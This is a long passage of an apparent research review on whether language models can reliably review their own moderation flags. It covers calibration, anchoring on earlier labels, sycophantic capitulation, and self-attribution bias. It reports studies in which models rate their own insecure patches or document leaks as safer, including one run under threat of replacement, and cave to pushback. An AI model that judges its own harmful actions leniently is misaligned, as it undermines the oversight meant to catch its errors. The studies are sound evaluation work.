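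*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring confidence on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. In a second call, it estimated the probability that the answer was true, and in three more calls it answered the question from scratch. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. The estimate from the second call scored 0.920 and 0.959, and agreement with the three extra answers scored only 0.765 and 0.790.

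Agreement did badly partly because the models repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer. The score was also coarse, since it used three samples and could take only four values, while the ChatGPT test used 20 samples. But the result fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that fully consistent errors persist as models get larger.

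The study had too few wrong answers to establish whether the second call's estimate was better or worse than the confidence stated at the start. For DeepSeek, the second estimate was clearly less well calibrated, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right. Asking for the probability in equivalent words, with the answers kept fixed, also moved 4 to 9% of the estimates across a threshold of 80%. These results suggest that a service should try asking the flagging call for a probability before adding a review by the same model. However, the results need repeating on harder material. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding that the stated confidence of seven leading models failed a statistical test of validity, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.95.

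Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked when a second call beats a score that is already available from the first. Five small models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, took two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. The models did not write answers. Phalod computed how probable each model found the text of each option and took the most probable one as its choice. One version of this score adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, which favours short options, and the other takes their average. A second call then showed the model the option with the best average and asked whether it was true or false. The AUROCs were:

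| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: second call | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

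On the science questions, the second call was the best signal for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, it never beat the better of the two single-pass scores, and TinyLlama usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. If at most 10% of accepted answers can be wrong, a service can accept 46% of Qwen-7B's science answers using the second call, compared with 33% using the summed score. On TruthfulQA, it can accept 0.3% using the second call and 12% using the summed score.

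Phalod suggests that a second check may catch slips in reasoning but not false beliefs, since a model that holds a false belief will endorse it again. This is only an interpretation, because the two tests also differ in other ways. If it is right, a review call should help when a model hastily flagged a text over the word "lethal", but do little when the model misunderstands the policy.

The results probably exaggerate the benefit of the second call on the science questions. The models first had to answer by choosing the option whose text had the highest average probability, which is a less natural format for them than the true-or-false question in the second call. This method also kept DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B from reasoning at length, as it normally does, and it got only 28% of the science questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its poor self-checking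 is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning models behave in normal use.

### Models that reason before answering

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* provides better evidence on reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.48 for the other models. All five reasoning models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But overconfidence grew as tasks became harder, and flagged messages are harder than average.

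A model can estimate its own limits accurately and still gain little from reviewing its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had models from several families check their own and one another's solutions. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked by a model from another family. The paper links this to how often the stronger families check their work unprompted while solving a problem, at rates of 73 to 96%. A review call should therefore find less to correct after a flagging call that reasoned carefully than it does in Claude Code, where the flagging call can't reason.

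When newer models misjudge their own answers, they tend to accept wrong ones rather than reject right ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports this bias for a model's own solutions and for solutions from models in the same family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) made a stricter comparison, using questions about medical images. It included only wrong answers, so a lenient checker could not look good by accepting right ones. After adjustment for each checker's leniency and for differences between the answering models and datasets, all six checkers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. A model might do this without favouring its own work, by repeating the mistake it made when answering.

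When a model reviews flags, this bias would lead it to uphold false positives. The older models that Huang and colleagues tested often made the opposite error, abandoning right answers, which would lead a reviewer to dismiss correct flags. The difference may come from the models or from the prompts, since asking a model to find problems makes it more likely to report some. A service therefore can't assume which of these errors its own reviewer will make more often.

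In *SVSR* (2026), checking an answer by solving the problem again was strongly biased towards confirming it. Checking by looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall. A review prompt could likewise ask what in the message or the policy would contradict the flag.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 400 hard maths and science problems. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual mistake. A larger share of the rejections were valid when the prompt demanded stricter checking of every condition. The same standard would suit reviews of flags, because a reviewer that clears the nurse's message after misreading the policy will probably misread it again on a message where that leads to the wrong verdict.

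Training can improve self-checking, but the gains need careful measurement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that such training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and better at judging another model's. In *When Verification Fails*, however, training Qwen3-8B to check claims with several conditions mainly made it reject more claims, without improving its reasoning. A reviewer trained on false flags could likewise learn to clear more flags without getting better at telling which ones are false.

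### Asking a model why it flagged something

If a model could accurately describe how it reached its verdicts, a service could ask it why it flagged a message and check the explanation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested a related ability. They measured how 12 model configurations from six companies behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own behaviour. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

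When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject. Seeing the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. But when the models saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor, at 0.35.

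That last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. In a cleaner test, one model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. Leading models described themselves no better than smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

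In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability to predict which questions they could answer, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This result and the preceding one can both be true, because whether a model knows a fact may show in how it processes a single question, whereas its tendency to give in to objections appears only across many conversations.

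Neither study asked models to explain individual flags, so the implications are indirect. If a model's stated reason for flagging the nurse's message is that the user asked for a lethal quantity, another model reading the same message would probably give the same reason, so the explanation is weak evidence about what caused the flag. It may still be a good reading of the message, and a reviewer can check it against the policy. To test the cause, the service could remove the word "lethal", or add a sentence about the intensive-care unit, and see whether the flag disappears.

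Asking a model how often it flags harmless messages would be even less useful. On evaluations where a high rate of some behaviour is harmful, the models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than their predictions about AI agents in general. A model would therefore probably understate its false-positive rate too. A record of its past flags and their outcomes is a better source, and the model has no special advantage in reading it. In the study, a separate model given a model's measured history predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same history (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

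### What changes when there is no answer key

Kadavath and colleagues were encouraged by the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, it is much easier to confirm that 67 times 73 is 4,891 than to find the two factors. Reviewing a flag doesn't have this advantage, because the flagging call and the review call both have to determine whether the message is harmful.

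Even in trivia, the labels used to score answers can be wrong or disputed. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong, but a manual check found that four of those answers were right and that one question had no agreed answer. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. The researchers checked only the apparent errors, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the scoring had marked right. Disputed labels are probably a bigger problem in content moderation.

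The same study accidentally tested flagging. DeepSeek wrote 100 factual claims about 20 people, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. Sonnet labelled 20 claims as contradicted by the article, but when the researchers checked those 20, they found that the article contradicted only five of them. The other 15 flags were false positives, even though Sonnet had a fixed source to check against and didn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

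Another experiment by Gou and colleagues comes closer to content moderation. ChatGPT wrote 25 continuations for each of 1,000 harmless openings, and for 19% of the openings at least one continuation scored as probably toxic. When ChatGPT criticised and revised its own text, the figure rose slightly, to 22%, so its own judgement didn't help. When it instead revised its text using scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, the figure fell to 4%. But the researchers also used Perspective to score the results, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could improve scores it had been shown, not that people would find the text less offensive.

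A model's self-knowledge is also limited when the verdict depends on the sender's intent. Suppose 60% of messages like the nurse's come from nurses and other professionals, and the rest come from people in danger. A perfectly calibrated reviewer that sees only the message will estimate a 40% chance that the flag is correct. That is above the threshold of about 9% for clearing the flag, so the reviewer should uphold it every time, and no nurse who sends such a message will get an answer.

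## Experiments in which the reviewer sees the earlier verdict

In most experiments on self-checking, the prompt doesn't indicate that anyone has already judged the answer. A prompt to review a flag often does, if only by asking whether the flag was a mistake. Researchers have measured how much this information changes a model's judgement by keeping the item fixed and changing only the text around it.

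Three invented review prompts for the nurse's question about a lethal dose serve as an illustration. One hides the verdict and reads, "Does the attached policy forbid answering this message?" This prompt doesn't push the model either way, but a model that misread the policy when it raised the flag may misread it again and uphold a false flag. The prompt also leaves out the reason for the flag, so the model could overlook a real warning sign and clear a correct flag.

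Another prompt includes the sentence "An earlier check marked this message as forbidden." If this anchors the model, it will uphold a flag that it would not have raised itself, and a real nurse will get no answer. The last prompt is "This message may have been flagged by mistake. Is it a false positive?" Here the main risk is that the model accepts the suggestion and clears a correct flag, so a user in danger gets the dose.

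### Random scores and wrong labels

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, with five each for summarising, reviewing code, creative writing and answering factual questions.

Each model graded each text under three conditions. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second version also said that the text was a revision. A third added the number of the attempt and a random "prior score" between 0 and 3.99. The researchers made 100 calls for every combination at each of four randomness settings, or 192,000 in total. Of these, 185,271 returned a usable score.

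Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included the prior score, even though that score was unrelated to the text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 compared with the plain prompt, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the falls were 0.41 and 14 points. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Among three Llama models, the average fell by 0.25 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.01 for the 8-billion model (the exception among the eight) and 0.03 for the 70-billion model.

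Every prior score was failing, because the study imitated a workflow in which texts that pass don't come back. A review queue is similar, since every item in it has already been flagged. The experiment doesn't show whether a high prior score would raise grades, and it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number shown beside it.

A mild prior score may skew the new grade as much as a severe one. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 put a 93% probability on the top grade for one piece of creative writing. When the prompt included a prior score, it was almost certain to give a 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. In a separate test on a summary, however, the grade rose somewhat with the prior score.

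The researchers also used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 wrongly, and GPT-4.1 then relabelled all 441.

GPT-4.1 found the right label for 48 of the 222 wrongly labelled messages (21.6%) when the prompt hid the classifier's label, and for 25 (11.3%) when the prompt showed it. The study's claim that the earlier label "blocks 48% of error corrections" refers to the relative fall between these two rates.

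The classifier had correctly placed 219 messages in one of the two non-compliant classes, and the researchers made up a wrong label for each. Some of these labels were "compliant", which amounts to clearing a correct flag, and others were the wrong kind of violation. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of the messages correctly without the made-up label in its prompt. When the prompt included the label, GPT-4.1 switched to it on 17 of those 167 messages (10.18%).

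Anchoring was not the main reason that GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistakes. It gave 146 of the 222 messages the same wrong label as the classifier when the classifier's label was hidden, and 181 when it was shown. Hiding the label would therefore have prevented 35 of the 181 repeated mistakes, though people may have mislabelled some of the other 146 messages.

The study tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model to analyse the item step by step before deciding, and the other warned it to disregard earlier results. On the compliance data, GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

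| Prompt | Classifier's errors corrected, label hidden | Classifier's errors corrected, label shown | Accuracy on the other 219, no label | Accuracy on the other 219, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, but it also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the messages the classifier had got right, and the label still influenced its judgements. The warning worked better, since the made-up labels no longer reduced accuracy and only 7 of 163 correct judgements changed to match them.

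Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning reduced the prior score's effect on grades. For the one summary the researchers tested, showing GPT-4.1 the prior score lowered its grade by 0.43 with the plain prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the grade no more than a prior score of 3.9 did, so a service that tested its warning only by varying the prior score would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed the bias.

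### Code marked safe or vulnerable

Anchoring was weakest on code review, where grades fell by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 on the other kinds of text. The code review average covers only five texts, and the models were grading quality rather than looking for security flaws.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found much larger effects when models had to decide whether code was vulnerable. They told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and tried both labels on every piece. The test included 435 vulnerable pieces of C or C++ and a harmless counterpart for each.

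In a separate test, the researchers left out the label and included a sentence about consequences in the prompt. One version said that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms, and the other said that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of code each model flagged when the alarming wording replaced the reassuring one.

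| Model | Label: vulnerable code | Label: harmless code | Consequences: vulnerable code | Consequences: harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 | +35 | +37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | +14 | +19 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +28 | +24 | +26 | +30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +20 | +23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9 | +9 | +36 | +31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | +20 | +21 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 | +21 | +22 |
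| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 | +30 | +27 |

Six models followed the label, while GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 went against it. GPT 5.2 flagged code marked "VULNERABLE" less often than code with no label. Mistral followed a weaker cue, a statement that the code had passed or failed its pre-merge checks. A service therefore has to test its own reviewer to learn which error showing it the earlier verdict will cause.

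In every case, the label raised or lowered correct alarms and false alarms by similar amounts. Whatever the label, about half of the flagged code was vulnerable, which is little better than chance when half of all the code is vulnerable. In signal-detection terms, the label changed the criterion but left discriminability about the same, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found for standing instructions.

The label had more effect when finding the flaw required following what the program does (an average change of 20 points) than when the flaw had a recognisable surface pattern (13 points). The nurse's message is probably more like the first kind, because it can't be judged from its words alone. However, the prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have kept the models from reasoning enough to overcome the label's effect.

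### Reasons fitted to a label

A service might try to detect anchoring by reading the reviewer's explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether explanations also shift to fit a label. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries. A single language model had written both summaries in each pair to say the same thing in different words, so neither was better. One summary was labelled as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older software. The researchers showed labels that they treated as true, swapped them, replaced them with an impressive but uninformative badge, or left them out.

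Even when a label didn't change the verdict, the explanation changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). This is weak evidence of bias, since any change to a prompt can alter the wording of the reply. Language closer to the description that the label favoured is stronger evidence. It appeared in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, 25 to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and at most 10% of those from each of the other three models. The badge had a similar effect in the two susceptible models.

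The changes in verdict are harder to interpret. With a simple prompt, the true labels moved verdicts towards the summary they favoured, but the swapped labels hardly did. Part of the effect may be a reaction to seeing any label. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

Tapwal and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first writes notes that quote the relevant passages, then scores the summaries using only those notes. When they showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, the models changed 75 to 85% of their verdicts with the simple prompt and 5 to 22% with the notes. When the models reasoned through fixed criteria without such notes, they changed 76 to 82%. But with the notes and no labels, the models called 82 to 94% of pairs a tie, which is correct for equal summaries but leaves few preferences for a label to change. A reviewer of flags can't call a tie, so the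 remedy needs a separate test on flag review.

For the nurse's message, the reviewer could quote the relevant words and the policy clause that covers them before it sees the flag. If it sees the flag's reason first ("the user asked for a lethal quantity") and then repeats it, the repetition adds little evidence that the flag is correct.

### Past cases and examples in the prompt

Verdicts on other items can also influence a reviewer. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with refund and claim requests under written policies. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. They then added three past cases to the prompt, each a copy of the request with a few details changed.

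One customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play because an update had removed the online mode. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. When the model was shown three past cases recorded as denied, it did not approve the request in any of six tries. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to "approve", it approved the request in all six.

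Across the 65 requests, the same change raised approval by an average of 42 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the record showed no decisions, the model approved the new request 26 points less often alongside past cases that deserved approval than alongside past cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker beside the deserving cases, as three hours of play would next to three customers who each played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 33 and 21 points.

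A reviewer that sees similar past flags might behave the same way. A record of cleared flags would push it to clear the nurse's message, but the plainly harmless content of those earlier messages might make hers look worse by comparison. In the refund study, these two effects partly cancelled when the past cases were correctly labelled. The model approved 44% of requests after seeing approved cases, 29% after seeing denied cases, and 55% after seeing no past cases.

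Recorded decisions had much less influence, 9 points, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request. Their influence was only 4 points in a test of that kind on requests that were mostly not close calls. The risk that past decisions will sway the reviewer is greatest when a service retrieves close matches for borderline flags, which is also when past cases seem most useful.

Some stored decisions will be wrong. When the researchers reversed a random quarter of them, DeepSeek's decisions shifted by 18 points toward the errors. Having a model decide each past case afresh before DeepSeek saw it reduced the shift to 10 points or less. But the model that re-decided the cases also made errors, and the method missed the target the researchers had set for their main measure.

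Worked examples in the prompt can cause a similar bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four worked examples and had it decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. When three of the four examples had the verdict "yes", the model accepted 86% of answers in one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% in another, where people accepted 63.5%. When three of the four were "no", its acceptance rate was within two percentage points of the human rate.

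The evidence comes from one small model and one set of mostly-"yes" examples, which also had a different mix of question types. It still bears on putting labelled flags in the review prompt to show how often flags are right. If 95% of flags are false, a representative sample will consist almost entirely of false positives, and the reviewer may clear far too many flags. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balanced examples, but these hide the true proportion of false positives, so the service would have to adjust the reviewer's probabilities afterwards to account for it.

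### Leading questions and challenges

Shahriar and colleagues tested prompts that included a sentence about consequences, which is close to asking a leading question. When the sentence was about delays from false alarms, models flagged on average 25 percentage points less of the vulnerable code than with a neutral prompt. The sentence about security breaches barely changed the share they flagged. Even GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3, which went against the explicit labels, flagged less when given the sentence about false alarms. If a review prompt opens with a complaint about too many false positives, the model is likely to clear correct flags as well as false ones.

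Other studies challenge an answer the model has already given, for example by asking "Are you sure?" In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model faced several kinds of pushback. They abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. A reviewer with these rates would clear a larger share of correct flags than of false ones, which is worse than clearing flags at random.

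These rates probably overstate the problem for flags, because a model that abandons a wrong answer to a factual question can switch to another wrong answer, whereas abandoning a false flag always corrects the error. The wording also affected the models differently. A bare "Are you sure?" changed Qwen's answers more than an appeal to authority or emotion, while an emotional appeal changed Llama's most.

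Doubting a model's answer and suggesting another one are separate influences. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from naming an alternative. Challenges that named no alternative made models abandon some right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. This distinction nearly disappears with flags, because there are only two verdicts and doubting one suggests the other.

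Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models with about 760,000 replayed exchanges. They compared each exchange containing a challenge with the same exchange without the challenging line. The models that gave way most when a user asserted the opposite verdict were not the ones that gave way most to a challenge that asserted nothing. Effects were several times larger on items that were close calls for the model.

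Pressure also shifted yes-or-no answers towards "no", so the wording of a service's question could matter. The shift would clear more flags if the prompt asks "Is this flag correct?" and uphold more if it asks "Is this a false positive?" A service can check for this by asking both questions in separate calls. If the model answers "no" to both, it has contradicted itself and neither answer should count.

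An uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct its mistakes when it has room to reason. Huang and Zhang describe one model that reworked problems and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) attributes this difference to how much a model is allowed to write before it answers.

One benchmark's standard challenge tells the model that it is wrong and demands a concise reply, followed by three exclamation marks. This mix makes some earlier results harder to interpret. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests versions without the demand for brevity or the exclamation marks, and versions that name an alternative answer, to separate these influences.

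A model that has room to reason can still give the wrong verdict. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under pressure over eight turns of conversation. Among the models that reasoned best, the most common failure was to reason correctly to the end and then give the wrong final answer. A service that stores the reasoning could look for such mismatches and send a person any case where the model concludes in its reasoning that the policy forbids a message but clears the message in its verdict.

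### When hiding the verdict loses information

An earlier verdict can be evidence. The anchoring experiments used random or deliberately wrong labels without telling the models. A careful person who trusted the earlier check would also move towards its verdict, and in ordinary use this would often be right.

Shahriar and colleagues reply that if a "VULNERABLE" label merely made a model look harder, it would find nothing in harmless code and false alarms would not rise. They add that models given a reassuring label missed flaws they had caught without it, even though the label doesn't remove the flaw. This is a good answer to the claim that labels only direct attention, but it is less convincing against the claim that labels are evidence. A reviewer who treats a "VULNERABLE" label as evidence will flag more code when unsure, whether the code is flawed or harmless, and will be more accurate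 overall if the label is usually right.

Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label on the compliance data, so they measured the harm from seeing wrong labels but not the benefit from seeing correct ones. If a correct label had raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, as much as a wrong one lowered it, showing the classifier's real labels would have added 17 correct judgements among the 219 correctly labelled messages and lost 23 corrections among the 222 wrongly labelled ones. At these rates, showing labels improves overall accuracy when more than about 57% of them are right.

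Many flags fall far short of that. In the invented service where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, only 4.5% of flags are correct, so a reviewer drawn towards upholding them would nearly always be drawn towards the wrong answer. If clearing a correct flag is much worse than upholding a false one, the pull could still be worth having, but the service could get the same caution by setting a stricter threshold for clearing flags.

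Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, measured how outside information both helps and hurts a model's checking. Four models checked answers that cited internet technical standards, and had to notice when a newer standard had replaced the one cited. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations.

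When the prompt also included a correct record of what had been replaced, the models caught 47 or 48. The record also reduced false alarms on 48 older standards that were still in force. Three of the models had each raised between 6 and 8 false alarms without the record and raised none with it, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 9 to 4.

The researchers then removed half of the entries, so that the record listed 24 of the replaced standards as still in force, but left the documents given to the models unchanged. On those 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro's catches fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B's from 13 to 0. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not restore the catches.

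Presenting the entry as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but the false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 raised none with the incomplete record, but it raised 10 with the note and 8 with the warning, about as many as with no record. The models seem to have either followed the record or ignored it, without weighing it against the documents.

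The catch rates suggest that GPT-5.5 would catch more outdated citations with the record than without it only if the record omitted fewer than about 1 in 15 replacements. For Gemini, the limit is about 1 in 9. Claude and Gemma caught fewer outdated citations from the documents alone, so a record that omitted almost a third of replacements would still help them. An imperfect earlier verdict likewise helps a weak reviewer more than a strong one.

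Hiding a bare verdict loses less information in a review queue, where every item has the same verdict. The reviewer cannot use "flagged" to distinguish a correct flag from a false one, and learns from it only that the message comes from a queue in which some share of flags is correct. If the reviewer returns a probability, the service can measure that share and adjust the probability to account for it.

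A flag's reason, score and supporting evidence differ from one item to the next, so hiding them from the reviewer can lose information. If the flagging call saw earlier messages in which the user talked about hoarding pills, the reviewer needs those messages too. The service can include them without saying what the flagging call concluded. A score is harder to show without revealing the verdict, but the service can keep it out of the prompt and combine it with the reviewer's probability afterwards. It should give the score less weight if the two calls tend to make the same mistakes.

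## Experiments on whether models favour their own work

A reviewer's verdict can also depend on whose work it is judging. If a check flags a coding agent's command to delete branches on a remote server, the simplest review is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether the command is safe, but the agent is then judging its own action. Researchers have tested whether this makes models more lenient, and whether models favour their own work even when nothing in the prompt identifies it as theirs.

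### The same action in two places

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action in different turns. In the neutral version, the user's first turn contained the action and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn version, the action appeared as the model's own turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. Self-attribution bias is how much better the rating is in either of the last two versions than in the neutral one.

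The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2025 or earlier, in four main settings. In the first, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers used the software's own tests to check whether the patches worked. In the second, they planted code comments that asked for something insecure, kept only the patches in which the model had complied, and then asked the model how risky each patch was or whether to approve it. The third setting was a set of 200 written scenarios of computer use, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The fourth was a simulation in which an assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

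On the software problems, neutral ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version, which means the chance that a broken patch gets a better rating than a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. The "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" labels that Shahriar and colleagues tested changed how readily models objected but not how well they told good code from bad. Self-attribution bias also makes models worse at telling good code from bad, so a service can't fully correct for it by moving a threshold.

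In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In the simulation with confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral version and 0 when the leak was its own. The opposite reversal was 5 to 10 times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think about insecure code, the bias did not change consistently.

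### A test that misses the bias

A service would normally test a reviewer on stored examples with known answers, most of them someone else's work, and the bias largely disappears in such a test. When models rated another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the prompt presented the patch as the rater's own earlier turn. The service would therefore expect about 1 error in 100 comparisons but get roughly 10 when the model reviewed its own work, and any threshold chosen on the stored examples would be wrong.

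Tests on stored examples can even suggest the opposite bias. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essay as their own. But models still showed some leniency in the computer-use scenarios, which none of them had written, so the bias doesn't always depend on the model having done the work.

Shared errors can't explain the drop on the software problems. If a model wrote a broken patch because it had misunderstood the problem, it should also misjudge the patch in a new conversation, but it hardly ever did. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model in some way recognises its own work when the conversation also presents that work as the model's own.

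The conversation seems to be necessary for models to favour their own work. Replying to a reader's question, the researchers compared the neutral ratings that models gave to their own patches and to other models' patches, and found that models were little more lenient towards their own. The comparison could have missed a small bias. Most raters seem to have scored GPT-5's patches below those of the smaller GPT-5-nano, which suggests that the ratings were only a rough measure of quality.

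### Self-preference or a hard question

Studies of self-preference look for favouritism without such cues. Typically a judge sees its own answer and another model's, with no names attached, and must pick the better one. A judge that usually picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because a strong model's answers may usually be better. Researchers therefore concentrate on questions where the judge's own answer was worse, according to an answer key or a panel of neutral judges.

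Those are also the questions the judge finds hard. A model that couldn't solve a maths problem may not recognise the right solution either. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, which looks like strong self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the effect comes from this. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and had the same judge choose again. Only the excess, the extra probability of choosing a worse answer when it is the judge's own, counts as self-preference. Some of their results were:

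| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | Exam questions | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths problems | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured.

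That average understates the bias where it remains, because it includes experiments in which a judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. These count as reductions of more than 100%. Among the results that stayed significant, the average reduction is about three quarters. The remaining bias was most consistent in the Qwen2.5 models and tended to be stronger in larger ones. It was similar when the researchers compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' answers that were wrong in the same way, so a shared mistaken conclusion doesn't seem to explain it. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

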